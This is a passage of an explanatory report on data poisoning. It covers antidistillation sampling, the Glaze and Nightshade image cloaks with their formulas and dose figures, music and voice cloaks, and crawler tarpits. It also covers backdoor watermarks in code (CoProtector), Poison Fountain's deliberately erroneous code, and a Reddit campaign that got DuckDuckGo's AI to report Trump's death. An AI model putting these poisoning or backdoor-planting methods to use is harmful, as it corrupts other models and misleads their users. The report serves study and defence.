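Gyevnár and colleagues call their technique "indirect data poisoning", but they state that it does not work through an AI system's training data. They also say the scenario has not yet been observed. The experiment shows that the agents were vulnerable in 2026, but gives no evidence that any company has exploited them.

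### Spoiling data to stop a copy

In all these cases the manipulator wants an AI system to favour its products or its version of the facts. An AI developer may instead poison data to make its own model's answers useless to a competitor that trains on them.

Distillation costs a competitor much less than developing a strong model from scratch. Answers that include step-by-step reasoning are especially valuable because they show how the stronger model reaches its conclusions. MITRE lists distillation under "Extract AI Model" and links it to intellectual property theft. OWASP's 2026 list includes model copying among the harms of uncontrolled use and recommends limiting how many requests each customer can make.

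Savani, Trockman and colleagues proposed a way to spoil the answers in *Antidistillation Sampling* (2025). A language model produces text by giving every possible next token a probability and then choosing one partly at random. Often several choices would serve the reader equally well. The method favours those that would do the most harm to a model trained on them. In simplified notation, each candidate token v gets a score:

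score(v) = log p(v) / τ + λ × D(v)

Here p(v) is the probability the model gives to token v, and τ, the temperature, controls how random the choice is. D(v) estimates how much worse a copying model would become at some task after training on v. The number λ sets how much this harm counts. The program chooses a token at random, with probability proportional to e raised to the score. If λ is 0, this is ordinary sampling.

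The developer doesn't know what model the competitor will train, so it estimates D with its own substitute model. It first works out which small change to the substitute's parameters would most increase the substitute's errors on the task. It then checks to which tokens the substitute assigns a higher probability after that change. Training on those tokens pushes a model in the same harmful direction.

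Suppose τ is 1 and a model has three possible next words. Two are sensible, with probabilities of 50 and 49.9 per cent, and one is nonsense, with a probability of 0.1 per cent. Let D be −1 for the first, +1 for the second and +3 for the third. With λ at 0.5, the model picks the second word 73 per cent of the time and the nonsense word only 0.4 per cent. A reader would hardly notice, but a competitor collecting thousands of answers would gather many more of the harmful choices. With λ at 4, the model picks the nonsense word 86 per cent of the time, and its answers become useless to everyone.

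Savani and colleagues found this trade-off in tests on mathematics problems. Stronger poisoning hurt the copying model more, but it also made the original model less accurate. For the same loss of accuracy in the original, poisoning still hurt the copies considerably more than making the answers more random did. The developer must decide how much quality paying customers should lose to hinder a competitor. It also has to run the substitute model alongside the main one, which adds to the cost.

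This is data poisoning in the strict sense, because the developer deliberately alters text that it expects someone to train on. Savani and colleagues write of poisoning the model's reasoning, but they call the method "antidistillation" and present it as a defence for the model's owner, whom they treat as the party under threat. Cloudflare, an internet-infrastructure company, likewise presents the decoy pages it serves to unwanted crawlers as protection for its customers.

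The US and Chinese governments have since come into dispute over distillation. On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of copying American models on an "industrial scale", as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). In talks in July, Chinese officials had already defended distillation as a standard technique, according to the Reuters report *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026). Many developers do distil models, often their own, and the practice is not in itself illegal. The US objects to the scale of the copying and the lack of permission. OpenAI and Anthropic both restrict the use of their models' answers to build competing models.

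### Is an AI company like an artist?

An artist who alters drawings to spoil them for AI training seems to be doing much the same as a company that alters its model's answers. Both change their own work in a way that harms only models trained on it, and both object to others profiting from that work without permission.

MITRE's *Erode Dataset Integrity* describes adversaries who manipulate part of a dataset to make it less useful, reduce trust in it and make its users waste resources on correcting errors. This description fits the artist, and it fits the AI company equally well once a competitor has collected the company's altered answers into a dataset. Yet under "Extract AI Model", the company is the victim and the competitor is the adversary. The catalogue has no corresponding entry that makes a developer the adversary for collecting an artist's drawings.

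One good reason to treat the company more favourably is that its customers accept terms of use, so a customer who distils the model against those terms is breaking an agreement. The owner of a crawler that copies a drawing from a public website has usually agreed to no terms, and whether the owner needs the artist's permission is legally disputed.

Other differences make poisoning easier to justify for the artist than for the company. An AI company can limit requests, close suspicious accounts or sue, while an artist who wants people to see a drawing online has few ways to keep crawlers out. The company's poisoning also makes its product slightly worse for honest customers. And a company that gathered its own training data from the web without asking has weak grounds to object when others learn from its output, even if its terms of use forbid it.

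The two cases are therefore alike in the act itself and in much of the justification, but not in the contract. They are also alike in harming people who had no part in the dispute, since users of a distilled model may get bad answers and users of an image generator may get bad pictures. A company that defends poisoning against distillation as protection cannot condemn an artist's poisoning merely because it affects innocent users.

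## How do artists and musicians alter their work to resist AI training?

Artists most often resist AI training with two free programs, Glaze and Nightshade. Both come from the University of Chicago laboratory that made the face-cloaking tool Fawkes, and both slightly change a picture before the artist posts it. Glaze is meant to keep a model from copying an artist's style. Nightshade is more aggressive because it can spoil what a model learns about a whole subject, such as dogs, for everyone who uses the model. Researchers have built similar tools for music.

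### How a generator learns a style

*Glaze* (Shan, Cryan and colleagues, 2023) describes how an image generator learns from captioned pictures. A feature extractor first reduces each picture to a list of numbers, its features, which record colours, shapes, textures and positions. Training adjusts the generator until it can closely predict these features from the caption. When a user later types a request, the generator predicts features for those words, and a decoder turns them into a picture. If the pictures captioned with an artist's name share certain brushwork and colours, the model learns to connect those traits with the name.

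Naming a famous artist in the prompt may be enough to get an imitation. To imitate a less famous artist, someone can fine-tune an openly available model on about 20 of the artist's pictures, which took 18 minutes on a cheap graphics card. In the first well-known case, a Reddit user published a model that imitated the American artist Hollie Mengert.

In 2022 artists began asking the Chicago laboratory whether Fawkes could protect their styles, but it could not, according to Scientific American's *Artists Are Slipping Anti-AI ‘Poison’ into Their Art. Here’s How It Works*. Ben Zhao, one of the laboratory's leaders, offered to build another tool, perhaps one that would track how much of each artist's work went into a model and let the artist claim a share of the profit. The concept artist Karla Ortiz replied that she wanted a tool that would make sure "bananas would come out" when someone typed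 her name into a prompt, according to Chicago magazine's *The Great AI Art Heist*.

### Glaze

Fawkes failed because face-recognition features mostly describe a person's identity, while an image generator's features describe everything it needs to redraw the picture. A cloak can change a picture only slightly before people notice. If it altered all the features at once, most of that change would affect objects and their positions rather than the artist's style.

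Glaze therefore starts by making a copy of the painting in another style. If x is the original, T the other style and S(x, T) the copy, Glaze solves this problem:

choose d to minimise the distance between F(x + d) and F(S(x, T)), while the visible size of d stays below p

As with Fawkes, F is the feature extractor and d is the cloak. The visible size of d is calculated with a standard measure of how different two pictures look to people, and the limit p is normally 0.05. The original and the copy show the same things in the same places, so their features differ mainly in style, and the cloak mainly changes the style features. Glaze picks T at random from styles that are moderately far from the artist's own. A model fine-tuned on the cloaked pictures associates the artist's name with a blend of the two styles.

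To test this, Shan and colleagues trained models to imitate 13 artists, four of them living, and asked other artists to judge the results. The judges rated the protection successful more than 93 per cent of the time, compared with less than 5 per cent for uncloaked work. The figure was still 87 per cent when only a quarter of the pictures were cloaked. In a survey of 1,156 artists, over 92 per cent were willing to post work cloaked at the normal strength, and about a third would accept four times that strength, which is plainly visible.

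The judges also counted the protection as successful if the imitation was simply bad. The researchers' attempts to undo the cloaks often damaged the pictures, which partly explains why the judges' ratings stayed above 85 per cent after those attempts.

### Nightshade and the dog that becomes a cat

Glaze works only if much of the material in a small fine-tuning set is cloaked. A general-purpose generator trains on hundreds of millions of pictures, so one artist's cloaked work would have little effect. In *Nightshade*, Shan, Ding and colleagues (2023) got round this by exploiting how few pictures in even a huge dataset concern any one subject. In LAION-Aesthetic, a collection of 600 million captioned pictures, only about 0.1 per cent of captions contain the word "dog", and over 92 per cent of nouns each appear in fewer than 0.04 per cent of captions.

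The crudest way to poison "dog" is to post pictures of cats with captions about dogs. This works with 500 to 1,000 pictures, but anyone who looks at them will see the mismatch. Nightshade hides it in three steps:

1. It selects real photographs of dogs whose captions are closely tied to the word "dog".
2. It asks an existing generator for "a photo of a cat" and keeps the typical cats that come out.
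3. It alters each dog photograph until the photograph's features resemble those of one of the cats.

With x now the dog photograph and a the generated cat, the third step is:

choose d to minimise the distance between F(x + d) and F(a), while the visible size of d stays below p

Suppose the extractor produced only two numbers, and that typical dogs scored (10, 0) and typical cats (0, 10). The dog photograph starts about 14 units away from the cat. The program makes hundreds of tiny changes to the pixels to shorten this distance, and might end at (2, 9), about 2 units away. People still see a dog, and the caption is still "a dog running in snow". A generator trained on many such pictures learns to produce features near (2, 9) for the prompt "dog", and the decoder turns these into a cat. If half the dog pictures were clean, its average prediction would be (6, 4.5), which matches neither animal.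 Real extractors produce thousands of numbers, none with such a clear meaning, but partly poisoned models did draw things like a six-legged dog.

Shan and colleagues tested this on four models. They trained one from scratch on a million pictures and updated three existing ones (Stable Diffusion 2, Stable Diffusion XL and DeepFloyd) with 100,000 new pictures each. They targeted 91 objects and 30 art styles. Fifty poisoned pictures made 70 to 80 per cent of the results wrong. The researchers write that fewer than 100 can completely control what Stable Diffusion XL generates for one prompt, although in their measurements 100 poisoned pictures gave a success rate of 85 per cent.

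The damage also spreads to related words, so a user can't avoid it by asking for a "puppy" or a "husky". For Stable Diffusion XL, an automatic classifier found these shares of wrong pictures:

| Words tested (average number) | 100 poisoned pictures | 300 poisoned pictures |
|---|---|---|
| The poisoned word itself (1) | 85% | 97% |
| Closest in meaning (5) | 76% | 96% |
| Fairly close (13) | 69% | 88% |
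| Loosely related (52) | 22% | 55% |
| All others (1,929) | 5% | 6% |

Clean models also got up to 8 per cent wrong, so the last row shows no damage. Some associations affect how damage spreads more than closeness in meaning does. Poisoning "fantasy art" also spoiled pictures in the style of the fantasy painter Michael Whelan, though the prompt didn't mention fantasy.

When the researchers added 100 poisoned pictures for each of 250 subjects to the training data, Stable Diffusion XL got worse at generating images of all kinds, and its scores fell below those of a generator from 2017. The 25,000 poisoned pictures would be a fifth of the new training data if the number of clean pictures stayed at 100,000.

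The small numbers also depend on how few clean pictures of the subject were in the new training data. If "dog" is as common in the 100,000 new pictures as in LAION-Aesthetic, only about a hundred of them were clean pictures of dogs, so 100 poisoned ones made up about half of the new dog pictures. For the model trained from scratch, the number of poisoned pictures needed rose in proportion to the number of clean pictures of the subject and related subjects, and was about 2 per cent of that number. LAION-Aesthetic has some 600,000 captions with "dog", so at that rate an attacker would need at least 12,000 poisoned pictures.

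The 250-document study found no such growth, probably because its trigger phrase never appeared in clean text. Nightshade has to override the correct meaning of a common word, which clean pictures keep reinforcing. It has some advantage because clean pictures vary a great deal and shift the model in different directions, whereas the poisoned ones all shift it towards the same cat.

### Making unlicensed training expensive

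The makers of Nightshade want AI companies to pay for pictures. Website owners can already ask crawlers to stay away, but Shan and colleagues point out that compliance is voluntary and that nobody outside a company can check whether it complies. Poisoned pictures would make ignoring these requests expensive, because a company would have to search millions of pictures for poison and, if it missed some, might have to go back to an older version of its model. Tech Newsday's *University of Chicago “Nightshade” poisons AI to protect artists* describes the strategy as raising the cost of unlicensed data until buying licences becomes more attractive.

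A company should prefer a licence once it costs less than filtering plus the expected damage from the poison that gets through. Shan and colleagues add that Nightshade would be useful even if companies could detect it perfectly, since they would then leave the marked pictures out, as the artist wanted. That would protect the artist's work but earn the artist no money, because a company that can cheaply discard poisoned pictures can keep using everyone else's for free. Zhao told Scientific American only that the approach could "theoretically" encourage companies to buy rights.

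Artists downloaded Nightshade 250,000 times in its first five days. The University of Chicago Magazine put Glaze downloads at almost seven million, and in 2025 the University of Cambridge gave a total of almost nine million for both tools. The downloads show that artists were interested, but not that anyone cloaked a picture or that a cloaked picture changed a model.

Mignon Zakuga, who illustrates book covers and video games, lost potential clients to AI pictures that often resembled her own. She now runs each new work through Nightshade and then Glaze, which can take hours, and she can sometimes see the changes they make to the image. She told Scientific American that this was a "necessary sacrifice".

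### Why the cloaks are fragile

An artist has to choose a cloak before knowing what an imitator will do with the picture. Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024) showed in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI* that this makes cloaks unreliable. They tested Glaze, the similar style cloak Mist, and Anti-DreamBooth, which is designed to prevent fake pictures of particular people. They cloaked work by five historical and five contemporary artists, processed it with ordinary image software that predated the tools, and then fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on the results.

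Paid online raters compared these imitations with imitations trained on the uncloaked originals. If the cloak made no difference, the raters would have chosen each kind half the time. With the most effective processing, they chose the imitation trained on cloaked work more than 40 per cent of the time for the typical artist, whichever tool had cloaked it. Even without processing, the figure for Glaze was 30 per cent, although the makers' own results implied at most 10. Hönig and colleagues had only used a common fine-tuning program with slightly different settings.

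The raters were not artists, because most artists Hönig and colleagues approached did not want to take part in a study of the tools' weaknesses. Artists might notice flaws that these raters missed. But buyers of illustrations are often not artists either, and an artist can lose work to an imitation that satisfies those buyers.

The makers of Glaze responded with version 2.1, which protects against the methods in the study. As with Fawkes, the update could not protect pictures already online, and the next imitator can adapt to the new version. Zhao calls digital security "a cat-and-mouse game". The makers had said from the start that Glaze was not a permanent solution and that they hoped it would help until the law caught up.

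Nightshade's chances depend more on whether a developer can recognise a poisoned picture. In the makers' tests, general-purpose filters caught fewer than half of them. But a developer can also download Nightshade, produce any number of examples and train a detector on them. Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues (2025) did this in *LightShed* and detected 99.98 per cent of the Nightshade pictures in their test without flagging any clean ones. Their program also removes the poison, so a developer could train on a detected picture instead of leaving it out. The program works on Glaze as well. *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that Glaze leaves regular patterns that recur across pictures, which makes its cloaks easier to remove.

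Foerster told the University of Cambridge that artists needed to know they were still at risk, and her co-author Ahmad-Reza Sadeghi said he wanted to "co-evolve defenses" with the artistic community. The LightShed team gives its code only to researchers who request it. This restriction will delay a casual imitator more than a large company, whose engineers could build their own from the published method.

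An imitator may no longer need a specialised program to weaken the protection on an image. In *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need...*, Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) used general image models, including FLUX and OpenAI's GPT Image 1, to attack six kinds of protection, among them Mist and several invisible watermarks. The models weakened all six and, in direct comparisons, did better than purpose-built tools, including LightShed. Newer and larger models were more effective. The researchers also tried to strengthen two of the protections against these attacks, but failed.

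### What protection is left?

Cloaking offers some protection, but how well it works depends heavily on the picture. In *How Well Is My Artwork Protected?*, Kang, Park and colleagues (2026) applied six cloaking methods at nine strengths to 300 artworks and trained a model on each cloaked picture. They did not test Glaze, Nightshade or Mist. They counted an artwork as protected if about half of the imitations had lost its style or were too distorted to use, a modest standard for an artist who fears being copied.

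When every picture got the same method and strength, 18 per cent of the artworks fell short of that standard on one measure of style, including 48 per cent of the quarter that were hardest to protect. The differences between artworks were larger than the chance variation between training runs, and pictures that were hard to protect with one method tended to be hard to protect with the others. Choosing the method and strength separately for each picture reduced the overall failure rate to 4 per cent without increasing the average visible change.

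These results apply when the imitator trains on the picture as posted. After strong processing of the kind Hönig and colleagues used, only 54 per cent of the artworks stayed protected, even with the protection at its highest strength. Kang and colleagues built a program that predicts which pictures will lose their protection, so that artists can decide whether to post them. It flagged 48 per cent of the artworks. A third of the flagged works stayed protected anyway, compared with 74 per cent of the rest.

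An artist who cloaks new work can therefore expect some protection against an amateur who downloads the pictures and fine-tunes an older open model without trying to defeat the cloak. Against someone determined to copy the artist, cloaking has perhaps an even chance of protecting a typical picture, and a lower chance for some. A large developer that looks for Nightshade can probably find it, and the artist then depends on the developer discarding the picture rather than removing the Nightshade. Cloaking does not protect copies that developers collected before the artist cloaked the work.

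All of this evidence about training comes from older generators. Kang and colleagues used Stable Diffusion 1.5, 2.1 and XL, and they leave open whether their findings hold for models with a newer design, such as FLUX and Qwen-Image. *VETO* (2026) addresses the related problem of protecting pictures from the newest AI editing tools, but nobody appears to have published a test in which a leading generator of 2026 was trained on pictures treated with Glaze or Nightshade. The older results don't show whether the cloaks would still mislead such a model, though the finding that stronger models remove cloaks better is a reason for pessimism.

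### Music and voices

Sound offers similar room for hidden changes, because a loud note can mask a quiet one close to it in pitch and time. HarmonyCloak, a tool for instrumental music, uses this room to make a recording seem to have nothing left to teach. As *A Survey on Unlearnable Data* (2025) explains, a music model learns by predicting each next moment of a piece from the moments before it. HarmonyCloak solves:

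choose d to minimise the sum of −log(probability the model gives to each actual next moment), while the size of d stays below a limit

Most of the poisoning described so far misleads the model, whereas HarmonyCloak tries to stop it from learning. Training changes a model to reduce its errors, so a recording that produces almost no error changes it very little. The error is summed over each moment of the recording. If the model gives the right continuation a probability of 10 per cent, that moment adds 2.3 to the sum, but at 99 per cent it adds only 0.01.

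A newer tool, MusicShield, works more like Glaze. It shifts a track's features towards those of another piece from a copyright-free library, making changes too small for listeners to hear. Its developers designed these changes to survive MP3 compression and pitch shifts. They trained music generators on either the original or the altered version of a public collection, using a single target piece, and report that the altered music steered the models towards that piece. They tested four generators (MusicLM, MusicGen, Jasco and Riffusion) and asked 470 music professionals and enthusiasts about the tool's effectiveness and sound quality.

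MusicShield is also meant to work when someone gives a finished model a song and asks for a hip-hop version. HarmonyCloak does not cover this use, and preventing it is not data poisoning, because the model is not being trained on the song. The developers have a commercial interest in the results. Jian Liu, who developed the core technology, is bringing it to market through the company ArtyShield, according to the UT Research Foundation, which licensed the technology to ArtyShield.

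*My Music My Choice* describes a cloak meant to protect singers' vocals from voice-copying software. Copies made from the cloaked vocals were much harder to understand than the cloaked vocals themselves, scoring 0.558 against 0.944 on a standard intelligibility scale where 1 is best. However, a garbled copy may still be recognisable as the singer's voice.

As with the picture tests, no published music test seems to cover the leading commercial systems of 2026. The four generators in the MusicShield study are older.

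## How do website owners and programmers feed false data to AI crawlers?

Changes to text are much harder to hide than changes to pictures or recordings, because readers notice wrong words. People who publish writing or code have therefore mostly tried to serve crawlers something different from what human visitors see. They turned to false data after gentler methods failed to keep crawlers away.

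### From requests to blocks

Since 1994, website owners have been able to post a file called robots.txt that lists which crawlers should keep out of which pages. Compliance is voluntary, but many owners have used it to try to keep AI companies out. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-AI in the Wild*, cite research on C4, a large dataset of web text, which found that more than 28 per cent of the dataset's most important and actively maintained sources became fully restricted between 2023 and 2024.

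Owners can also block crawlers by having the server refuse their requests. By July 2025 more than a million Cloudflare customers had chosen to block AI crawlers. But a server can block only the crawlers it recognises, and the operator can tell from a block that the crawler has been detected. According to Cloudflare's *Trapping misbehaving bots in an AI Labyrinth* (2025), operators then change their methods and the cycle repeats.

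### Endless mazes

A tarpit lets the crawler in and wastes its time. The best-known one, Nepenthes, appeared in January 2025 and is named after a genus of carnivorous pitcher plants. According to Ars Technica's *AI haters build tarpits to trap and trick AI scrapers*, its creator wanted to give robots.txt "teeth" and began planning the tarpit after Facebook's crawler made more than 30 million requests to his site.

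The creator of Nepenthes, who goes by Aaron B, explained to 404 Media how it traps crawlers. A typical crawler downloads a page, collects its links and downloads the linked pages. Nepenthes answers every request with a page of random links that lead back to Nepenthes, so the crawler never runs out of pages to fetch. Nepenthes also sends each page very slowly. *Feeding the Crawlers* (Silvers, 2026) classes it as a traditional slow tarpit, a type of program previously used against spammers.

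Nepenthes can fill its pages with text from a Markov chain, a simple program that picks each word according to which words followed the previous one in some sample text. Suppose the sample is "The whale swam under the ship. The ship sank in the storm." Here "ship" is followed once by a full stop and once by "sank", so the program chooses each half the time. It might write "The whale swam under the ship sank in the storm." Every pair of neighbouring words occurs in the sample, but the sentence makes no sense. A model trained on enough of this text might learn bad patterns from it, but a filter can recognise it more easily than a well-written falsehood.

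Iocaine, released in the same month, stands in front of an existing website and sends generated pages to the crawlers its owner wants to trap. The pages contain strings of words, titles and more links, but no articles. Zhang and colleagues ran a crawler on a copy of Iocaine and on an ordinary site with pages of similar size and the same number of links per page. The crawler finished the ordinary site after 395 requests. On Iocaine, it found an average of 4.37 new addresses per request, and more than 5,000 were still unvisited when the researchers stopped it after 1,500 requests. A crawler's operator can avoid this endless crawling by limiting the number of pages it takes from one site.

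Tarpits can trap even crawlers that obey robots.txt. Zhang and colleagues found that the robots.txt file on the Nepenthes site disallowed only the download directories, not the maze. That omission conflicts with the aim of using tarpits to enforce robots.txt. Other site owners can avoid the problem by disallowing the maze in their own files.

Cloudflare turned the maze into a commercial service in March 2025, when AI crawlers were sending its network more than 50 billion requests a day, just under 1 per cent of the total. If a customer switches on AI Labyrinth and Cloudflare detects a crawler that ignores instructions to stay out, it adds hidden links from the customer's pages to pages that an AI model wrote in advance. People can't see the links, so any visitor who follows four in a row is almost certainly a program, which helps Cloudflare recognise the same crawler elsewhere. The service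 is free, but it improves the bot detection that Cloudflare offers its customers.

Cloudflare says it keeps the decoy pages factual because it doesn't want to add misinformation to the web. The pages are about real science that has nothing to do with the customer's site. AI Labyrinth is therefore intended as a decoy, not as data poisoning. Cloudflare still offered it in August 2026, according to its documentation page *AI Labyrinth*.

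### Marked code and swapped words

A proposal for programmers to poison training data openly predates these mazes by several years. In 2021 GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, released Copilot, an assistant trained on public code to write programs. Many programmers objected. Some open-source licences let people reuse a program only if they release the resulting software under the same licence, and Copilot was closed. *CoProtector* (Sun, Du and colleagues, 2021) proposed that programmers add poisoned functions to their repositories (published project folders) and post a clear notice saying so. A crawler that respected the notice would skip the repository and avoid the poison.

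CoProtector can poison code by replacing the names in a program with random words, or by swapping a line for a similar one from elsewhere in the project, so that the program still follows the rules of the language but does something else. It can also reverse the meaning of the comment that explains a function, changing "save json file" to "delete json file". These changes are meant to make a model worse in general.

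A different set of changes plants a backdoor that works as a watermark. The owner puts unusual features in the code and its comment, and a model trained on them learns to produce one when it sees the other, the trigger. If the owner later suspects a company of using the code, they can give its model the trigger and test statistically whether the other feature appears, without access to the training data. This poisoning serves mainly as evidence and need not make the model noticeably worse for anyone else.

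In tests by Sun and colleagues, poisoning just 0.1 or 1 per cent of the training examples was enough to confirm the watermark every time within 500 queries. Poisoning 10 per cent reduced a model's accuracy by 7.3 per cent. Damage of that kind would take a great many participants, since few groups could poison a tenth of all public code. Sun and colleagues suggested adding repositories full of poison, together with "bluff" repositories that carry the warning but contain none. A bluff takes its owner almost no effort and makes the real poison harder to find. CoProtector was a prototype, tested on models that did much narrower jobs than today's coding agents.

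Writers can use a font to feed false text to crawlers. TechSpot's *This free font can trick AI scrapers into swallowing gibberish* (2026) describes ShieldFont, which the Brazilian studio Seneda & Abrucio made with Playtype, a type foundry in Copenhagen. A font file can contain rules for replacing some shapes with others, which designers normally use to join pairs of letters neatly. ShieldFont puts decoy words into a web page's code, and its rules display them as the original words. In an example from Fstoppers' *A New Font Reads Normally to You but Feeds AI Scrapers Nonsense*, a visitor reads that a knight rode his horse into battle, while a crawler that collects only the code gets "engine" instead of "horse".

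The font swaps about a quarter of the content words for others with the same grammatical role, so the sentences stay fluent and have a better chance of passing filters that remove gibberish. But its makers told Creative Bloq (*Type designers have created a free font that "poisons" AI*) that someone targeting a particular site could inspect the font and reverse the swaps. A crawler that reads a screenshot of the page would also get the true text. Other software that reads the code, possibly including search engines and the screen readers that blind people use, could pick up the false words too.

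### Poison Fountain

Poison Fountain is the most openly hostile of these projects. Zhang and colleagues date its release to December 2025, but Landymore (2026), in *Engineers Deploy "Poison Fountain" That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*, wrote on 12 January that it had launched the week before. On the project's website, its creators say they agree with Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who became a prominent critic of AI, that machine intelligence threatens the human species. They then state their aim: "we want to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems."

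The project runs a web service that produces text and code with deliberate errors. Website owners either hide links to it in their pages or set up their servers to pass crawlers' requests on to it. The crawler then receives poisoned material that seems to come from the owner's site. Because the material changes with every request, a developer can't remove it by searching for known passages.

The text often reads like technical documentation. Zhang and colleagues reproduce a program that should write out a list if there is one and an empty value if there isn't, but does the opposite. A sports report mentions the Fort Worth Astros, a nonexistent baseball team. About two-thirds of the outputs the researchers checked contained a clear error, so the rest may have been harmless.

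In *Poison Fountain*, a discussion that the user atomic128 started on the programmers' forum Hacker News, a commenter posted another sample and asked whether anyone could find its mistakes at a glance. The program calculates how large the Earth looks from a Starlink satellite. With R as the Earth's radius and h as the satellite's height, the correct formula is:

angle = arcsin(R / (R + h))

For a radius of 6,371 km and a height of 552 km, the angle is 67 degrees. The poisoned program sets R to 7,381 km and subtracts the height instead of adding it, so the fraction becomes 7,381/6,829, or 1.08. No angle has a sine above 1, so the program would stop with an error. Anyone who ran it would notice, but a crawler collects code without running it.

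Other commenters thought that AI companies would easily filter out the poison. They suggested looking for unusual word patterns, using a smaller language model to check whether a text makes sense, or training a test model on a batch of data to see whether the model improves. One predicted that the companies would use the free supply of poison to improve their filters. Zhang and colleagues later found that one public filtering pipeline for code let most of the poison through, though companies' private filters may be stricter.

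A commenter raised a more basic objection, pointing out that the documents in the 250-document study all taught the model the same response to the same trigger. Poison Fountain's documents share no trigger and contain many different errors. One reverses a condition, another gets a number wrong, and correct code elsewhere contradicts both. Enough of this material might make a model somewhat less reliable.

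Website owners who join also take a risk, because their servers pass on whatever the service sends, which lets a stranger control part of what they publish. If the operator sent something illegal, it would appear under the website owner's address.

#### Who is behind it?

Landymore's article repeats a claim from the technology site The Register, whose anonymous source said that the project's members work for major US AI companies. If so, people with inside knowledge of training would think poisoning worth trying. But Landymore names none of the members and offers no evidence beyond this one source, who had an interest in making the project sound important. Zhang and colleagues, who studied the project's Reddit forum in detail, write of a single developer and do not identify an employer.

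The same source told The Register that regulation could not stop a technology that had already spread around the world, and called Poison Fountain a weapon. This goes much further than the aim of Nightshade's makers, who wanted to push companies towards buying licences.

The developer opened the Reddit forum in February 2026 and posted instructions for common types of web server, along with a copy of the service on the anonymous Tor network. From February to June the developer announced 11 new versions of the generator. Participating sites did not have to install them, because they fetched their poison from the central service. Miasma, a tool that others released in March, forwards crawlers' requests to Poison Fountain. A separate tool, Slopinator, packs poisoned code into repositories and uploads them to GitHub.

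This shows steady work on the software but is little evidence of the movement's size. The developer wrote 53.6 per cent of the forum's posts with a known author and 22.9 per cent of its comments. Of the 306 discussions, 39.5 per cent included a claim that the poison was effective and 16.3 per cent included doubts. Zhang and colleagues conclude that data poisoning by opponents of AI depends on a few developers, while most other participants promote the tools, discuss them or question them.

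### Different reasons for using the same tools

The people involved in these efforts want quite different things, though press reports often treat them as one revolt against AI. Landymore, for example, compares Poison Fountain with artists' tools and mentions copyright lawsuits, although the project's stated aim has nothing to do with copyright. TechRadar likewise discusses artists' and authors' disputes over training data in an article about people who want to get false facts into ChatGPT and Gemini.

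Some website owners only want crawlers to stop overloading their servers. A Techdirt article that mostly defends the freedom to crawl public pages accepts that AI crawlers can slow websites down or take them offline, and that some owners can't afford better equipment. Nepenthes began as a response to this problem. These owners would have no complaint if crawlers visited less often and obeyed robots.txt, even if AI companies then trained on every page they were allowed to collect.

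Others object to AI companies using their work without permission or payment. Thomson, Angus and colleagues (2026) note in *‘Manners for machines’* that AI companies have trained models on creative work without paying its authors, and have used pirated books. Publishers also fear losing advertising and licensing income. AI companies could settle these complaints by licensing the work, but not by crawling websites more considerately.

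Fear for jobs is harder to address, because a model trained entirely on licensed work could still replace the people who produced it. Stuff (2026) compares data poisoning with sabotage in labour disputes, such as hotel workers putting salt in the sugar bowls. The comparison fits people defending their livelihoods better than it fits Poison Fountain, whose statement is about human survival, not wages. Licences, pay rises and crawlers that follow websites' rules would not address a fear of extinction, so the project's supporters would have a reason to continue until the companies stopped.

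People can support the same tool for different reasons. On Hacker News, one commenter welcomed Poison Fountain because it might push companies to crawl more efficiently and so reduce bandwidth bills. Another took it for a form of copy protection that gives real data to companies that pay and poisoned data to those that steal, though someone replied that the project's website doesn't read that way at all. A third commenter wanted people to lose trust in language models, and a fourth hoped that worse AI would give people more time to stop it. The number of people who use a tool therefore doesn't show how many share its maker's aims.

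### Did Donald Trump die of rabies?

Opponents of AI had their most famous success in June 2026 with Search Assist, an optional feature of the search engine DuckDuckGo. It displayed false claims that Donald Trump had died of rabies on 7 June, that Vice President JD Vance had also died, and that Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. had been involved.

The story came from r/poisonai, a Reddit forum with about 45,000 members that is separate from Poison Fountain's. Its members post absurd claims, such as that blue whales are orange, and reply to one another as if the claims were true. A favourite claim was that Vance had died of rabies. AdNews' *Poison groups are 'lobotomising' AI systems* (2026) quoted a post saying that Kennedy had promised Trump superpowers from Vance's bite, citing an article that Kennedy had written in red crayon on a Waffle House colouring sheet. Reddit told AdNews that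 it had taken no action because the forum was clearly satire.

Several reports describe the incident as if the chatbot had learned the story. AdNews wrote that DuckDuckGo's language model had "absorbed and regurgitated" it. A machine-written summary in the OECD's *DuckDuckGo AI Spreads False Trump Death Story After Reddit Data Poisoning* (2026) attributes the error to "poisoned training or input data", which leaves open the key question of whether the story came from the model's training data or its input.

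DuckDuckGo's AI answer falsely claiming that Donald Trump had died of rabies cited two sources, according to AI Incident Database's *Incident 1644* (2026). One was an article on a site called WKNA49, which had presented the story as news, and the other was an unrelated ABC News report about a man in Ohio. Tom's Guide's *DuckDuckGo's AI falsely claimed Donald Trump died of rabies* says that the answer drew on Reddit and calls WKNA49 an official news channel, but the citations do not include Reddit. The story spread on Reddit, and the answer then relied on a news-style page that repeated it.

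The wording of the search also mattered. AdNews says that users had asked whether the president was dead, but a published screenshot shows the search "when did trump die of rabies". That query presupposes his death and sends the software looking for pages that combine Trump, death and rabies. The WKNA49 article matched perfectly, while genuine news about a living president would not. The journalist who presented himself as a hot-dog champion had exploited a similar lack of genuine matching pages.

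DuckDuckGo explains in its help pages that Search Assist looks for web pages, writes a short answer from them and links to one or two as sources. It could therefore repeat the story without any change to the language model. The company said Search Assist had been "deliberately tricked". It corrected the result and planned further updates.

To test whether the campaign had affected training, someone would have to ask the underlying model neutral questions with search switched off and compare its answers with those of a version trained before the forum existed. Neither Tom's Guide nor AdNews describes such a test. Forum members complained in character, as a joke, that other AI models kept describing Vance as alive, which suggests that any wider effect was limited.

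The DuckDuckGo case involved planting false material for retrieval, though the forum calls it poisoning. Robbie Ford, a media researcher at Monash University, told AdNews that companies do much the same when they try to get their brands into AI answers. Ford said that whether people call it poisoning or a brand campaign depends on their perspective.

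## How widely are these tools used, and does their output reach training data?

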